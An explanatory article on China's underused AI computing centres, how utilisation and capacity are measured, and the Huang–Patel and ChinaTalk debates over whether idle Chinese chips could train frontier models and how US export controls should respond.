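# China's unused AI computing capacity and whether it could train frontier models

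## What "unused computing capacity" means

China has built hundreds of data centres for artificial intelligence in recent years. Officials call them intelligent-computing centres (*zhisuan zhongxin*), and they house AI chips rather than ordinary servers. More than 500 were in operation by June 2026, according to *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) that cites the National Data Administration. Many of these centres are reportedly little used, while Chinese AI companies say they cannot get enough computing power.

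The contradiction matters because China might be able to use its spare capacity to train frontier models, the most capable of their day. Such a training run needs tens of thousands of advanced chips or more. The United States restricts the sale of these chips to China, and a large idle reserve would weaken the effect of those restrictions.

"Unused capacity" may mean data center halls without chips, idle chips, or factories that could make more chips. Idle chips could in principle be used right away. An empty hall needs chips first, and a factory with spare capacity still has to make them.

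### From an empty hall to a running job

To build a data centre, an operator starts with land and a building, then adds a grid connection and a cooling system, followed by racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. The cooling system must be able to remove heat equal to all the electricity the machines draw. Any of these parts can be ready but unused. For example, a hall may be finished before its substation, or have power before any servers arrive.

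A data centre's power and cooling can also be the wrong size for AI servers. Chinese planners count space in "standard racks" of 2.5 kilowatts each. 杨 and 何 (2022) reported in *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进*, a China Securities Journal article, that the north-western city of Qingyang planned to add 150,000 of them by the end of 2023, or 375 megawatts. But Nvidia rates its standard server with eight H100 AI chips at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so a single server can draw about as much power as four standard racks. A total in standard racks is best read as an amount of power, since it doesn't show how many AI chips are present.

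The chips are the next stage. Irene and Nick write in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that "racks are useless without chips". Chinese sources usually count chips as "cards", after the circuit boards that carry them.

A weak network between AI cards wastes some of their computing capacity. 虎嗅网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), a commentary by the Xinzhi Observatory, argues that 1,000 cards with low-bandwidth links and crude scheduling may achieve less than 200 well-tuned ones. Software can also hold a centre back. Most AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and engineers have to adapt them before they run well on other makers' chips. 经济日报's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Economic Daily, describes projects whose own staff did not know the chips' low-level software libraries. Utilisation stayed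 low for a long time, then rose above 80% on the same hardware after the manufacturer's engineers came in to tune the system.

Finally, a customer must have a job to run. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* reported a proposal on this from Zheng Zheng, deputy general manager of a Shanghai network company, at a conference in November 2026. He wants operators to count the days from when a contract is signed until the customer's first production task runs stably. He calls the goal "workload available", as opposed to "data center available", which describes a site that is ready on paper.

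### Training and inference

AI chips are mainly used for training models and for running finished models in response to requests, which is called inference. Training and inference put very different demands on a data centre.

A model is a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive phase, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Thousands of chips share the work on each batch. Each chip uses its portion of the data or the model to calculate how the parameters should change. The chips then pool their results over the network, update the parameters and begin the next batch together. Because each chip must wait for the others' results, the whole group can go only as fast as its slowest chip. One broken chip can halt the run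 until engineers restart it from the last saved copy (a checkpoint). A training cluster is a group of chips linked closely enough to do this kind of work.

Pre-training a model with more than 100 billion parameters takes a cluster of around 10,000 high-end cards, according to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The report's main example is OpenAI's GPT-4, which it describes as using 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 100 days. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and frontier training runs have grown a great deal since then.

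Inference is easier to divide than training. A copy of a model fits on one server or a small group of servers, and each user's request is independent, so an operator can spread the work over many small sites. Memory matters more than raw arithmetic because the chips must hold the whole model and read it quickly. Distance from users also matters because it adds delay, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信通院) says a text chat service can tolerate about 50 milliseconds. Demand varies by time of day, so inference chips may be fully used at the busiest hour and have plenty of spare capacity at four in the morning. Those quiet hours are of little use to a training run that needs the same chips without a break for months.

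A site can therefore suit one kind of work but be nearly useless for the other. The same institute considers a small centre, with about 100 PFLOPS (roughly what 100 H100 chips deliver), adequate for inference and fine-tuning on models with up to about ten billion parameters. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a special task.

### The units

China's official totals for computing capacity are in EFLOPS, a measure of speed. One FLOPS is one arithmetic operation per second on numbers with a decimal point, a PFLOPS is a million billion FLOPS, and an EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS. The totals add up the chips' theoretical peak speeds, which no chip sustains in real work.

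Peak performance depends on the number format. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP8 in 8. Shorter numbers are less exact but quicker to process. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second in FP16 and about twice as many in FP8, so one EFLOPS is about 1,000 H100s in FP16 and about 500 in FP8. In FP64, the 64-bit format used in scientific supercomputing, it is about 15,000. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信通院) gives a national total of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 and labels it FP16. If it had used FP8 ratings for chips like the H100, the total for the same hardware would have been about twice as large. A total without a label is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of two, and comparing two countries' totals is of little use unless both use the same format.

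To add up different chips, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's speed by that of an H100 in the same number format. An A100 reaches about 312 trillion operations a second in FP16, roughly a third of an H100's speed, so GPT-4's 25,000 A100s come to about 7,900 H100-equivalents. Because the conversion compares only arithmetic speed, it leaves out memory, the links between chips and the state of the software, any of which can determine whether a cluster is fit for training.

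A card-hour is one AI chip available or working for one hour, so a centre with 1,000 cards can offer 8.76 million card-hours a year. A price survey by 中国信通院 found that operators in China generally quote fine-tuning and inference by the card-hour but pre-training by the server per month. The difference reflects how the customers work. The GPT-4 run comes to 60 million card-hours, but 60 million spare card-hours in short gaps at hundreds of sites could not support such a run, because training requires the chips at the same time and in the same cluster.

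Megawatts measure electrical power, so they describe a data center's buildings better than the chips inside. One megawatt can run about 98 of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers, or about 780 chips, if none of the power goes to cooling. Totals in megawatts often include unbuilt sites. 虎嗅网 gives a total of 12.5 gigawatts (12,500 megawatts) for the northern city of Ulanqab in June 2026, but that includes planned as well as operating capacity, and about 1.2 gigawatts were online there in 2025.

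The choice of unit depends partly on who is counting. According to the same article, local governments judge their projects by money invested, racks and PFLOPS, while the companies that might use them look at card-hours, the share of racks in use and the cost of inference. A centre can therefore meet all its official targets before it runs any jobs.

### Five measures of use

"Utilisation" has no single meaning either. The Xinzhi Observatory's commentators distinguish at least five measures that the industry uses, and any one of them can be high while another is low.

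| Measure | What it compares | What a high figure can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Rack-up rate | Rack space with equipment in it, against all rack space | Machines that nobody has switched on |
| Power-on rate | Machines that keep running, against machines installed | Machines that run without work |
| Chip utilisation | The load on the chips, against a full load | Work that runs slowly |
| Effective training utilisation | Training actually accomplished, after losses to waiting, breakdowns and checkpoints | Work that nobody pays for |
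| Commercial utilisation | Capacity that brings in orders and cash | Rented chips that stand still |

"Utilisation" can refer to the top row of this table or to the third. *名词解释*, a glossary from the Beijing city government (北京市政府), defines a data centre's "utilisation" as the number of racks in use divided by the total number of racks. A utilisation of 70% by that definition doesn't measure how much the chips are used. In *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, a commentary for the business-news outlet Yicai, 郭 (2026) puts the rack-up rate of China's large centres, those with clusters of 10,000 cards, at generally over 70%, and their server utilisation at between 25% and 40%.

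Even a careful operator may not know how busy its chips are. University of Chicago's *Utilization*, a status page for a research cluster, reports that the cluster's chips were in working order for 94.6% of the hours in the year to date, and that the scheduling software assigned 77.7% of those hours to jobs. Chips were therefore assigned to jobs for 73.5% of all hours. But the software records only the assignment, and the university warns that an assigned chip may have run at full capacity or waited for data the whole time.

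Engineers usually measure how effectively a cluster is used in training by model FLOP utilisation, the share of its theoretical maximum computation that goes into the model. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) regards 40% to 50% as a good result. So even a well-run cluster that trains a model day and night leaves half or more of that maximum unused, mostly because chips are waiting for memory or for one another. Better engineering might recover some of this loss, but nobody could rent it out as spare capacity because the chips are already in use.

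This affects how one should read the most common figure in the debate, a utilisation of about 30%. Zhang Jin, a general manager at the cloud-computing company Tencent Cloud, arrives at it with a formula that 虎嗅网's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) reproduces. He multiplies a centre's rated computing power by 0.6, for how fast the chips run compared with their rating, and then by 0.5, for how fully they are loaded:

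1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

By Zhang's numbers, only half of the capacity is open to another user. The rest of the 70% shortfall comes from chips that are in use but running slowly, and a new customer at the same centre would presumably have the same problem.

### One centre in the west

Chinese commentators often repeat a case from the state-run newspaper Science and Technology Daily that shows how empty racks and idle servers together waste capacity. An intelligent-computing centre of about 1,000 cards was built more than 20 kilometres outside an unnamed western city. According to Irene and Nick, the builders chose the site for its cool weather, cheap land and clean energy. Equipment filled less than 50% of the centre's rack space, and utilisation of the installed servers was below 30%. The centre cost more than 30 million yuan (about $4.4 million) a year to run.

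Suppose that the 1,000 cards are the planned total and that cards fill the racks evenly. Fewer than 500 were then installed, and the work they did would have kept fewer than 150 busy:

0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

Less than 15% of the planned capacity was in use. If both rates were at their upper limits, the unused 85% would consist of 50 percentage points of empty racks and 35 points of idle installed chips. Only the idle chips, about 350 cards' worth, would have been available for immediate use.

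The starting figure is somewhat uncertain because "thousand-card scale", the phrase in the Chinese retellings, could also mean that the centre already owned 1,000 cards and had built far too many racks. In that case, just under 300 cards would be in use. It is also unclear whether "actual utilisation" in the retellings refers to hours in use or to the load on the chips.

This centre's output equalled that of 150 cards running constantly, or about 1.3 million card-hours a year, so each useful card-hour cost more than $3 in running expenses alone. If all 1,000 cards had been busy and the bill had stayed the same, each card-hour would have cost about 50 cents.

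The centre's 350 idle cards would add very little to frontier training. They could supply about 3 million card-hours a year. Even if each card matched an A100, they would take around 20 years to supply the 60 million card-hours used to train GPT-4.

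## Two opposed views: ample spare capacity, or scarce usable compute

A few hundred idle cards at one western centre tell us little about the whole country. People who agree that China has empty data centres draw opposite conclusions from them. In the best-known exchange, from the April 2026 podcast interview *Jensen Huang*, Patel asked Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, whether American companies should sell AI chips to China. Huang answered that China already has plenty of computing power. Patel argued that China is short of it, though he said he was playing devil's advocate and had not made up his mind.

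A few days earlier, the American company Anthropic had announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic held back the public release so that others could repair them first. This prompted Patel to ask whether China would threaten American security if it had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies.

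### Huang's case for abundance

Huang first argued that Anthropic trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of fairly ordinary hardware, and that China has such hardware in abundance. If so, China is already past the point that worries Patel, and refusing to sell it chips comes too late. Huang gave no figures for Mythos, and he may not be especially well placed to know them, since Anthropic, by Patel's account, does most of its work on chips that Google and Amazon designed.

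Huang's main argument is that plentiful energy can make up for weak chips. Many chips can share AI work, so a country with weak chips can use four or ten times as many, as long as it can power them. He said China has data centres "sitting completely empty, fully powered", and compared them to its ghost cities. The United States is short of electricity, so Nvidia has to get as much work as possible out of each watt. A country with cheap, plentiful power can ignore efficiency and run older chips.

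Chip specifications support him up to a point. Blablová and Rahman (2025) compiled them for the research group Epoch AI in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Nvidia's B200 performs 2,250 trillion operations a second in FP16 and draws 1,000 watts. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 752 trillion and draws 700 watts. Three 910Cs therefore match one B200's rated FP16 performance but use about twice the electricity. A country with spare power can supply that electricity, but it still needs three chips in place of one.

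Huang thinks China has the chips too. He called 7 nm chips "essentially Hopper", the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, and said developers trained most of today's models on Hopper. He also said that Huawei sold "millions" of chips in a record year and that China's chip factories have too much capacity. Patel objected that Chinese chips have slower memory. Huang replied that Huawei is a networking company and can connect its chips optically, much as Nvidia joins 72 chips in its NVL72 system. He added that he would go back to 7 nm "in a heartbeat" if Nvidia could never get any more advanced manufacturing capacity.

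Huang also considers hardware less important than what people do with it. Transistors improved by about 75% in the three years between Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, yet he rates Blackwell 50 times better. He credits the difference to architecture and computer science. He also says China has half of the world's AI researchers, and that the chip shortage has pushed them towards very efficient algorithms. The Blackwell example partly undercuts his argument, because much of the improvement over Hopper comes from Nvidia's own chip design and networking, which a Chinese laboratory cannot get by writing better algorithms.

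If China already has enough chips, as Huang argues, selling it more looks harmless, and Nvidia would profit if Washington agreed. In 2025 he complained to investors that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). His financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but he offered few figures that anyone could check.

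Huang also conceded that the United States has "100x more" computing power than anywhere else, and that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because they are better. Patel asked how Nvidia's chips could be so much better if China would do just as well without them. Huang answered that buyers take what they can get, and that Nvidia's advantage is mainly that its chips are easier to program. His position is consistent if some fixed amount of computing power is enough to build a dangerous model and China has that amount. But if more computing power always helps, a hundredfold American lead is a reason to think China doesn't have enough.

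### The case for scarcity

Patel denied that there is any such fixed amount, arguing that each added chip helps a developer train a better model. He cited estimates that China has about a tenth of America's computing power, because export controls keep it from getting the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. He accepted that China could eventually train a model like Mythos with that much, but he was concerned about when. Even a month's lead gave Anthropic time to let American companies repair their software. He argued that chips also matter after training, because running a million copies of an AI hacker is far more dangerous than running a thousand.

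The empty data centres fit Patel's argument at least as well as Huang's. China may already have sites where it could install more chips, whereas a country without spare power would have to build one first. Patel told Huang that China has so much energy that more chips would mean more computing power.

A US rule of January 2026 caps shipments of Nvidia's H200 chip to China at half the number bought for use in the United States. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, estimated American purchases at 1.7 million, which would allow China 850,000. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so this would be 850,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, a reply to the interview, puts China's whole stock at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so the sales could add about a third. At 780 chips to the megawatt, the 850,000 chips would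 need about 1,100 megawatts before cooling, slightly less than Ulanqab alone had online in 2025.

Chinese companies also behave as if good chips were scarce. Patel pointed to remarks by the founder of DeepSeek and the leaders of Alibaba's Qwen team that a lack of computing power holds them back. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang himself acknowledged that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

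Companies would be unlikely to smuggle in Nvidia chips if the idle chips at home could do the same work. Huang could answer that they prefer Nvidia's software, and the smuggling is consistent with that. Either way, the idle Chinese chips seem to be a poor substitute for Nvidia's.

Blablová and Rahman reached a more cautious verdict nine months before the interview. They found that Chinese chips were catching up. The best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, and three times as fast in 2025. The bigger problems were chip supply and software. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips entered China legally. Developers used Western hardware to train more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. Programmers often described CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, as unstable and badly documented.

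A calculation by Blablová and Rahman shows why a national total can mislead. Huawei was aiming to make 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025, which could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year. GPT-4's cluster could have performed at most about 7 × 10²⁵ during its training run, so a year of the Ascends' time equals almost 150 such runs on paper. Blablová and Rahman still doubted that the chips could produce a leading model, because dozens of developers share them, inference takes up a substantial part of the chips' time, and large Huawei clusters have had poor model FLOP utilisation.

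Blablová and Rahman say that China must pay much more to train frontier models, not that it is unable to train them. They expect this to keep China at a disadvantage for the rest of the decade. Their production figures are from 2025, so they cannot refute what Huang said about Huawei's sales a year later.

ChinaTalk disputes those sales more directly, counting only about a million Chinese chips that matter for AI, most of them Ascends, where Huang had said "millions". Huang had also said that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips, but that category includes the controllers in cars and washing machines, and such chips are useless for training a language model.

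### Two countries with equal totals

To show why totals mislead, ChinaTalk imagines two countries, Nvidiana and Huaweiopolis, that each have 2 million H100-equivalents.

| | Nvidiana | Huaweiopolis |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier chips | 300,000, closely linked in a handful of data centres | 50,000, scattered over several clusters |
| Middle tier | 600,000 H100s and H800s | 450,000 older Hopper variants and Chinese chips such as the Ascend 910B |
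| Older or weaker chips | About 650,000 | Nearly 6.5 million |
| All chips | 1.55 million | About 7 million |

ChinaTalk concludes that Nvidiana can train the next generation of frontier models and that Huaweiopolis cannot, however many more chips it adds. Weak chips lack the shortest number formats and have slower memory. Each one does less, so a job needs more of them, and they have to exchange data more often over the network, which is the slowest part of the system. ChinaTalk argues that at some size, the chips spend so long waiting for one another that adding more achieves nothing.

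ChinaTalk does not show how the tiers add up to 2 million, but the speeds that Blablová and Rahman list allow a rough check. A B200 is worth about 2.3 H100s in FP16 and an A100 about 0.3. If Nvidiana's frontier chips are B200s and its older ones are A100s, its total in millions is:

0.3 × 2.3 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.3 ≈ 1.5

That is half a million short, although newer chips such as Nvidia's Vera Rubin could make up the difference. In Huaweiopolis, the frontier and middle tiers total 0.3 to 0.6 million, depending on how many of the middle chips are Ascends. The 6.5 million weak chips must supply the other 1.4 to 1.7 million, which works out to a plausible 0.2 to 0.3 per chip. The two totals may therefore not be quite equal, but Nvidiana's would be the smaller one, which leaves the argument intact.

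The example shows that a country's total computing power is not enough to work out how large a model it can train, since more than 70% of Huaweiopolis's computing power is in its weakest chips. A large total for China therefore does not establish that it can train frontier models. The same is true of idle chips, because a million idle H100-equivalents could be one excellent cluster or several million weaker cards that nobody wants.

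ChinaTalk's comparison doesn't prove that Huaweiopolis is incapable of frontier training, because it changes several things at once. Nvidiana's chips are better on average, but it also has six times as many of the best ones and keeps them together. Huaweiopolis's best chips are scattered only because ChinaTalk put them in different places. If Huaweiopolis's government pooled its top two tiers of chips, it would have 0.3 to 0.6 million H100-equivalents, against 1.3 million in the same tiers of Nvidiana. This would be a serious handicap, but the pool would still be at least 35 times the size of the cluster that trained GPT-4. ChinaTalk answers that real Chinese companies compete too fiercely to pool their chips, which may well be true but is a claim about politics and business rather than hardware.

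The claim that more chips cannot close the gap is also too strong, at least for a single system. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips and outperforms Nvidia's NVL72, according to a letter on the H200 from the House Select Committee on China (2025), which favours tighter controls. Huang is therefore right that Huawei can combine weaker chips, but it is less clear whether this works across tens of thousands of them. The CloudMatrix also needs more than five times as many chips as the NVL72, so China would use up a limited supply much faster. The letter quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that "China has no power constraints, just silicon constraints."

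ChinaTalk also leaves out that weak chips can take over inference and free the strong ones for training. Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to do this, using Huawei's chips for inference and Nvidia's for training. Huaweiopolis could do the same with its 6.5 million weak chips. ChinaTalk says that slow memory would make these chips bad at inference, but it also describes many of them as "inference-oriented", which partly contradicts that claim.

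China and the United States do not actually have equal amounts of computing power. If Patel's figure of a tenth is roughly right, China is behind in both amount and quality, and the American lead doesn't depend on the thought experiment. The example is more useful for showing why China's idle chips shouldn't be counted as if they were all alike.

### What each side concludes about chip sales

Huang wants to sell to China, with the newest chips going to American customers first. He thinks a ban would push Chinese developers onto Huawei's hardware, that they would then design their openly available models to run best on it, and that the rest of the world would follow. In written remarks to Congress in December 2026, he accepted that national security requires some limits on sales but repeated that a complete ban would speed up China's chip industry.

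Patel doubted that sales would keep Chinese customers loyal. He pointed out that Apple and Tesla sold excellent products in China for years and Chinese rivals still overtook them there, and that American AI companies already move their models between different makers' chips. Huang answered that computing platforms are much harder to replace than cars. His argument could hold even if China is severely short of chips, and Patel's point about added chips holds even if China has a great many. The amount of spare capacity affects how much a sale would help China, but it can't settle the policy question alone.

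Huang's opponents favor different policies. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the analyst McGuire thinks the United States should ban all AI chip exports to China. ChinaTalk favors concentrating enforcement on the most powerful chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wants to limit both the quality and the total number of chips exported.

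Moolenaar set out his plan in an August 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, summarised in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025). Under it, American companies could sell China chips that were at most marginally better than those it can make at scale, and the government would aim to hold China's total AI computing power to 10% of America's. Moolenaar hoped this would keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware without letting them catch up.

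In April 2026 he turned the plan into a bill, the SCALE Act. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), would have the Commerce Department identify the best chip that China makes in large enough numbers to meet at least 25% of yearly demand in China and the other countries the bill covers. American companies could then seek licences for chips up to 10% better. If no Chinese chip met the 25% threshold, the department would refuse all sales.

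The law's effect would therefore depend on facts that Huang and his critics dispute. If Huawei makes millions of chips, one of them may pass the test and allow better American exports to China, but if it makes few, China would get none. Only chips physically made in China count, and ChinaTalk says much of Huawei's current production relies on a stockpile of parts from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

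The bill sets a stricter cap on total computing hardware than the earlier one, although ChinaTalk welcomed it as a move away from such a cap. The Commerce Department would by default refuse any licence that raised the hardware available to China and the other listed countries above 5% of America's, half the earlier limit. The count includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely abroad. If China already has a tenth of America's total, it is over the limit and would probably get no licences. If it has a hundredth, as Huang says, its stock could grow fivefold before reaching the limit. Idle chips would count towards the 5% if they were advanced enough to meet the bill's definition of AI hardware, but empty data-centre halls would not.

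Neither cap is law. The American Institute of Physics page *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors for the bill, and PolicySoup's bill tracker, *SCALE Act* (2026), shows it still in committee. Congress has moved faster on three other measures, which its leaders want to attach to the annual defence bill. Scott backed them on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

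Washington still allows sales of the older H200 case by case. But ABC News reports that Nvidia recently announced it was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China. Nvidia made the announcement during the 11 days between Huang's resignation as chief executive and his reinstatement. China may therefore get far fewer than the 850,000 chips that the January rule would permit.

### The facts in dispute

Huang and his critics agree that China has spare power and buildings, and that Nvidia's chips are better than Huawei's. They differ on these points:

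- **How many AI chips China can make.** Huang speaks of millions and of factories with capacity to spare. ChinaTalk counts about a million chips and expects only 300,000 to 600,000 of Huawei's flagship 910C in 2026.
- **How much computing power a frontier model takes.** Huang considers the amount behind Mythos ordinary and says that China has it. Patel thinks that China could get there, but later, and that the best model will always go to whoever has more.
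- **Whether many weak chips can replace a few strong ones in a single training run.** Huang trusts Huawei's networking to make up for slower chips and memory. ChinaTalk expects the network to become the bottleneck.
- **Whether China can bring its chips together.** Huang says that it could "aggregate" them if it wanted to. Blablová and Rahman see dozens of developers with a share each.

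## The view that China has a surplus and a shortage at once

While Huang and Patel argued over whether China has enough computing power, many people in the Chinese industry think it has too much of one kind and too little of another. Zheng Zheng, the Shanghai network executive who proposed the "workload available" measure, said at the November 2026 conference that Yicai Global covered, "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time."

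On this view, the best chips are scarce and busy, while weaker or badly placed ones lack customers. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese trade newspaper Digitimes, describes the same split. It attributes the shortage of advanced capacity to growing use of language models, and the underuse of some lower- and mid-tier capacity to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and customers.

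### How the glut arose

Critics often blame Eastern Data, Western Compute, a policy Beijing launched in 2022. About 80% of China's computing power was then in the east and 70% of its renewable energy in the west, according to Irene and Nick. The plan was to build data centres where power was cheap and send them work from the crowded coast. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, named eight hubs. Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia are remote, while the other four hubs surround large cities such as Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Chengdu.

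The NDRC justified the policy by noting that electricity can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs. But an AI centre's main expense is its chips. Irene and Nick cite a colleague's estimate that electricity is only about 5% of the total three-year cost of a 400-megawatt facility. Western solar power can cost as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, against up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east, according to ASPI Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article from an Australian think tank. Even a centre that got the full benefit of that difference would cut its total cost by only about 3%:

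5% × (0.43 − 0.19) / 0.43 ≈ 2.8%

If its chips were busy 3% less of the time than an eastern centre's, the whole advantage would be gone.

Local governments offered developers subsidies, tax benefits and low rents in the hope of attracting industry. Shaanxi province, which was not one of the hubs, built 22 large data centres to try to become one. Officials whose superiors judge them by investment and rack counts also benefit from a new centre even if nobody uses it. 虎嗅网's article on the 500 centres traces this to a national goal of self-sufficiency in computing. Self-sufficiency is hard to measure, so local officials pursued it by building data centres, which they can count and officially open.

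The article counts 458 tenders related to intelligent-computing centres in 2024. Dong'e county in Shandong had planned a 1.5 billion yuan centre. Many builders assumed that state-owned companies and government agencies would buy the computing power, but those customers bought less than expected, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, which summarises a 2025 Reuters report.

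Private companies added to the glut. In 2023 so many of them began training language models that the Chinese press called it the "battle of the hundred models". ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* draws on two Chinese articles from November 2024, one in the magazine Caijing and one on the technology site TMTPost. A planner at one large technology company told Caijing that it had paid 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official prices and had bought up small distributors' leftover stock. Speculators bought chips too. A technical expert told TMTPost that many of them came from outside the industry and "thought hoarding hardware could make money". They put the chips in whatever data centre they could find, without solving problems such as breakdowns.

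Then demand for training fell. By October 2024 the government had approved 188 models, and developers were still training only about 10% of them, according to TMTPost. Nearly half the developers had moved on to applications, and over 30% of the models had shown no progress since approval. ChinaTalk warns that TMTPost gave no source for these numbers. Caijing reports that the largest companies also slowed down, because their models had nearly caught up with GPT-4 and there was no clear next generation to follow.

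Caijing estimates that China added about a million more AI chips in 2024. About 700,000 were H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and 300,000 came from Huawei. By September 2024, renting Nvidia chips in the cloud was cheaper in China than in the United States.

At the time, this could have been a temporary lull. Cloud and telecoms companies told Caijing that capacity was sufficient for now but would run short later, and some experts expected the lull to end by mid-2025. Demand rose as they expected, but much of the capacity stayed idle. Less than 40% of China's available card-hours in 2025 were used, according to figures from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology that 虎嗅网 cites. A lull can't explain why chips sat idle during a shortage. Continued building explains part of it, but if the new chips were what customers needed, those who were short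 of capacity should have used them.

### Mismatches by chip, hour and place

Zheng divides the problem into three mismatches. The first is that the chips don't suit the work. Some owners, for example, have many chips but no large cluster for training. An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, describes "fake 10,000-GPU clusters", whose owners add together the chips at several sites that each have a few hundred or a few thousand.

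Caijing found the most idle capacity in clusters owned by local governments and state telecoms operators, and partly blamed their Chinese chips, which it considered usable but not yet good to use. The telecoms operators bought many of these chips. China Mobile alone invited bids for more than 9,200 Ascend servers, which would contain roughly 36,000 to 74,000 chips.

The second mismatch is in timing. Zheng says operators don't vary their prices to even out demand between busy and quiet hours. Lower prices at night could attract work that can wait, such as processing a large archive of documents. Sun Tianyin, a part-time researcher at Tsinghua University, suggests moving flexible jobs to times and places with spare renewable power.

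Geography is the third reason that surplus and shortage coexist. Places with cheap power lack customers, who are concentrated where power is short. According to an industry-ministry newspaper that Irene and Nick cite, many eastern companies are reluctant to move work west because of the network delay, and some western hubs still consist mainly of ordinary servers. Staff are also scarce in the west. A 2021 industry report found that 87.5% of data-centre workers were in northern, eastern and southern China.

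These mismatches can make each other worse. Training can tolerate delay, so remote centres should suit it, but many lack the large clusters and good chips it requires. The hardware at a western centre may therefore suit inference instead.

Building data centres in the west sometimes makes sense. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, has cheap power and is close to Beijing, and 虎嗅网 lists it, along with Qingyang and Zhongwei, among the cities attracting companies such as DeepSeek, ByteDance and Huawei. The centres without customers seem to offer little besides cheap power.

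### Signs of shortage in 2026

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that almost no card in the company's cloud servers was idle, according to 虎嗅网. On 19 November 2026 he added that AI computing power was short worldwide and especially in China, according to 东方财富网's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：AI算力全球依然供不应求 国内近两年尤其紧缺* (2026). Alibaba rents out computing power, so it has an interest in telling investors that demand is strong, but its spending suggests that it also believes this. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that its capital expenditure rose 60% in the July–September quarter, to 50.5 billion yuan. Wu's statement about idle cards covered only Alibaba's own, so local-government centres could still be empty.

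DeepSeek has begun to ration its free chatbot. In mid-November some users reached a daily limit in less than two hours, and notices gave a lack of computing power as the reason, according to 冀 (2026), in *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了*. Traffic to one of its models through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, had risen from 15.8 trillion to 59.2 trillion tokens a week in two months. Limits on a free product are weak evidence of a national shortage, since any company might impose them, but DeepSeek had also had at least five partial outages or service problems since October, some of which affected paying developers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that his team knew how to train better models but was held back by computing power.

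DeepSeek's trouble is hard to explain under the mismatch view, because running a chatbot is inference, the work idle chips should handle best. DeepSeek's models may be too large for small centres. Another possible explanation is that demand nearly quadrupled in two months, leaving little time to adapt unfamiliar hardware. Neither problem would make the idle chips permanently useless.

Xie Rendong of Tencent Financial Cloud told the November conference that computing-power rental grew 62% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. It is unclear whether he meant prices or volume, and only higher prices would point to scarcity. Higher volume could just mean that companies are renting chips they would once have bought. Xie expects this shift to raise rentals from 5% to 30% of supply in three years.

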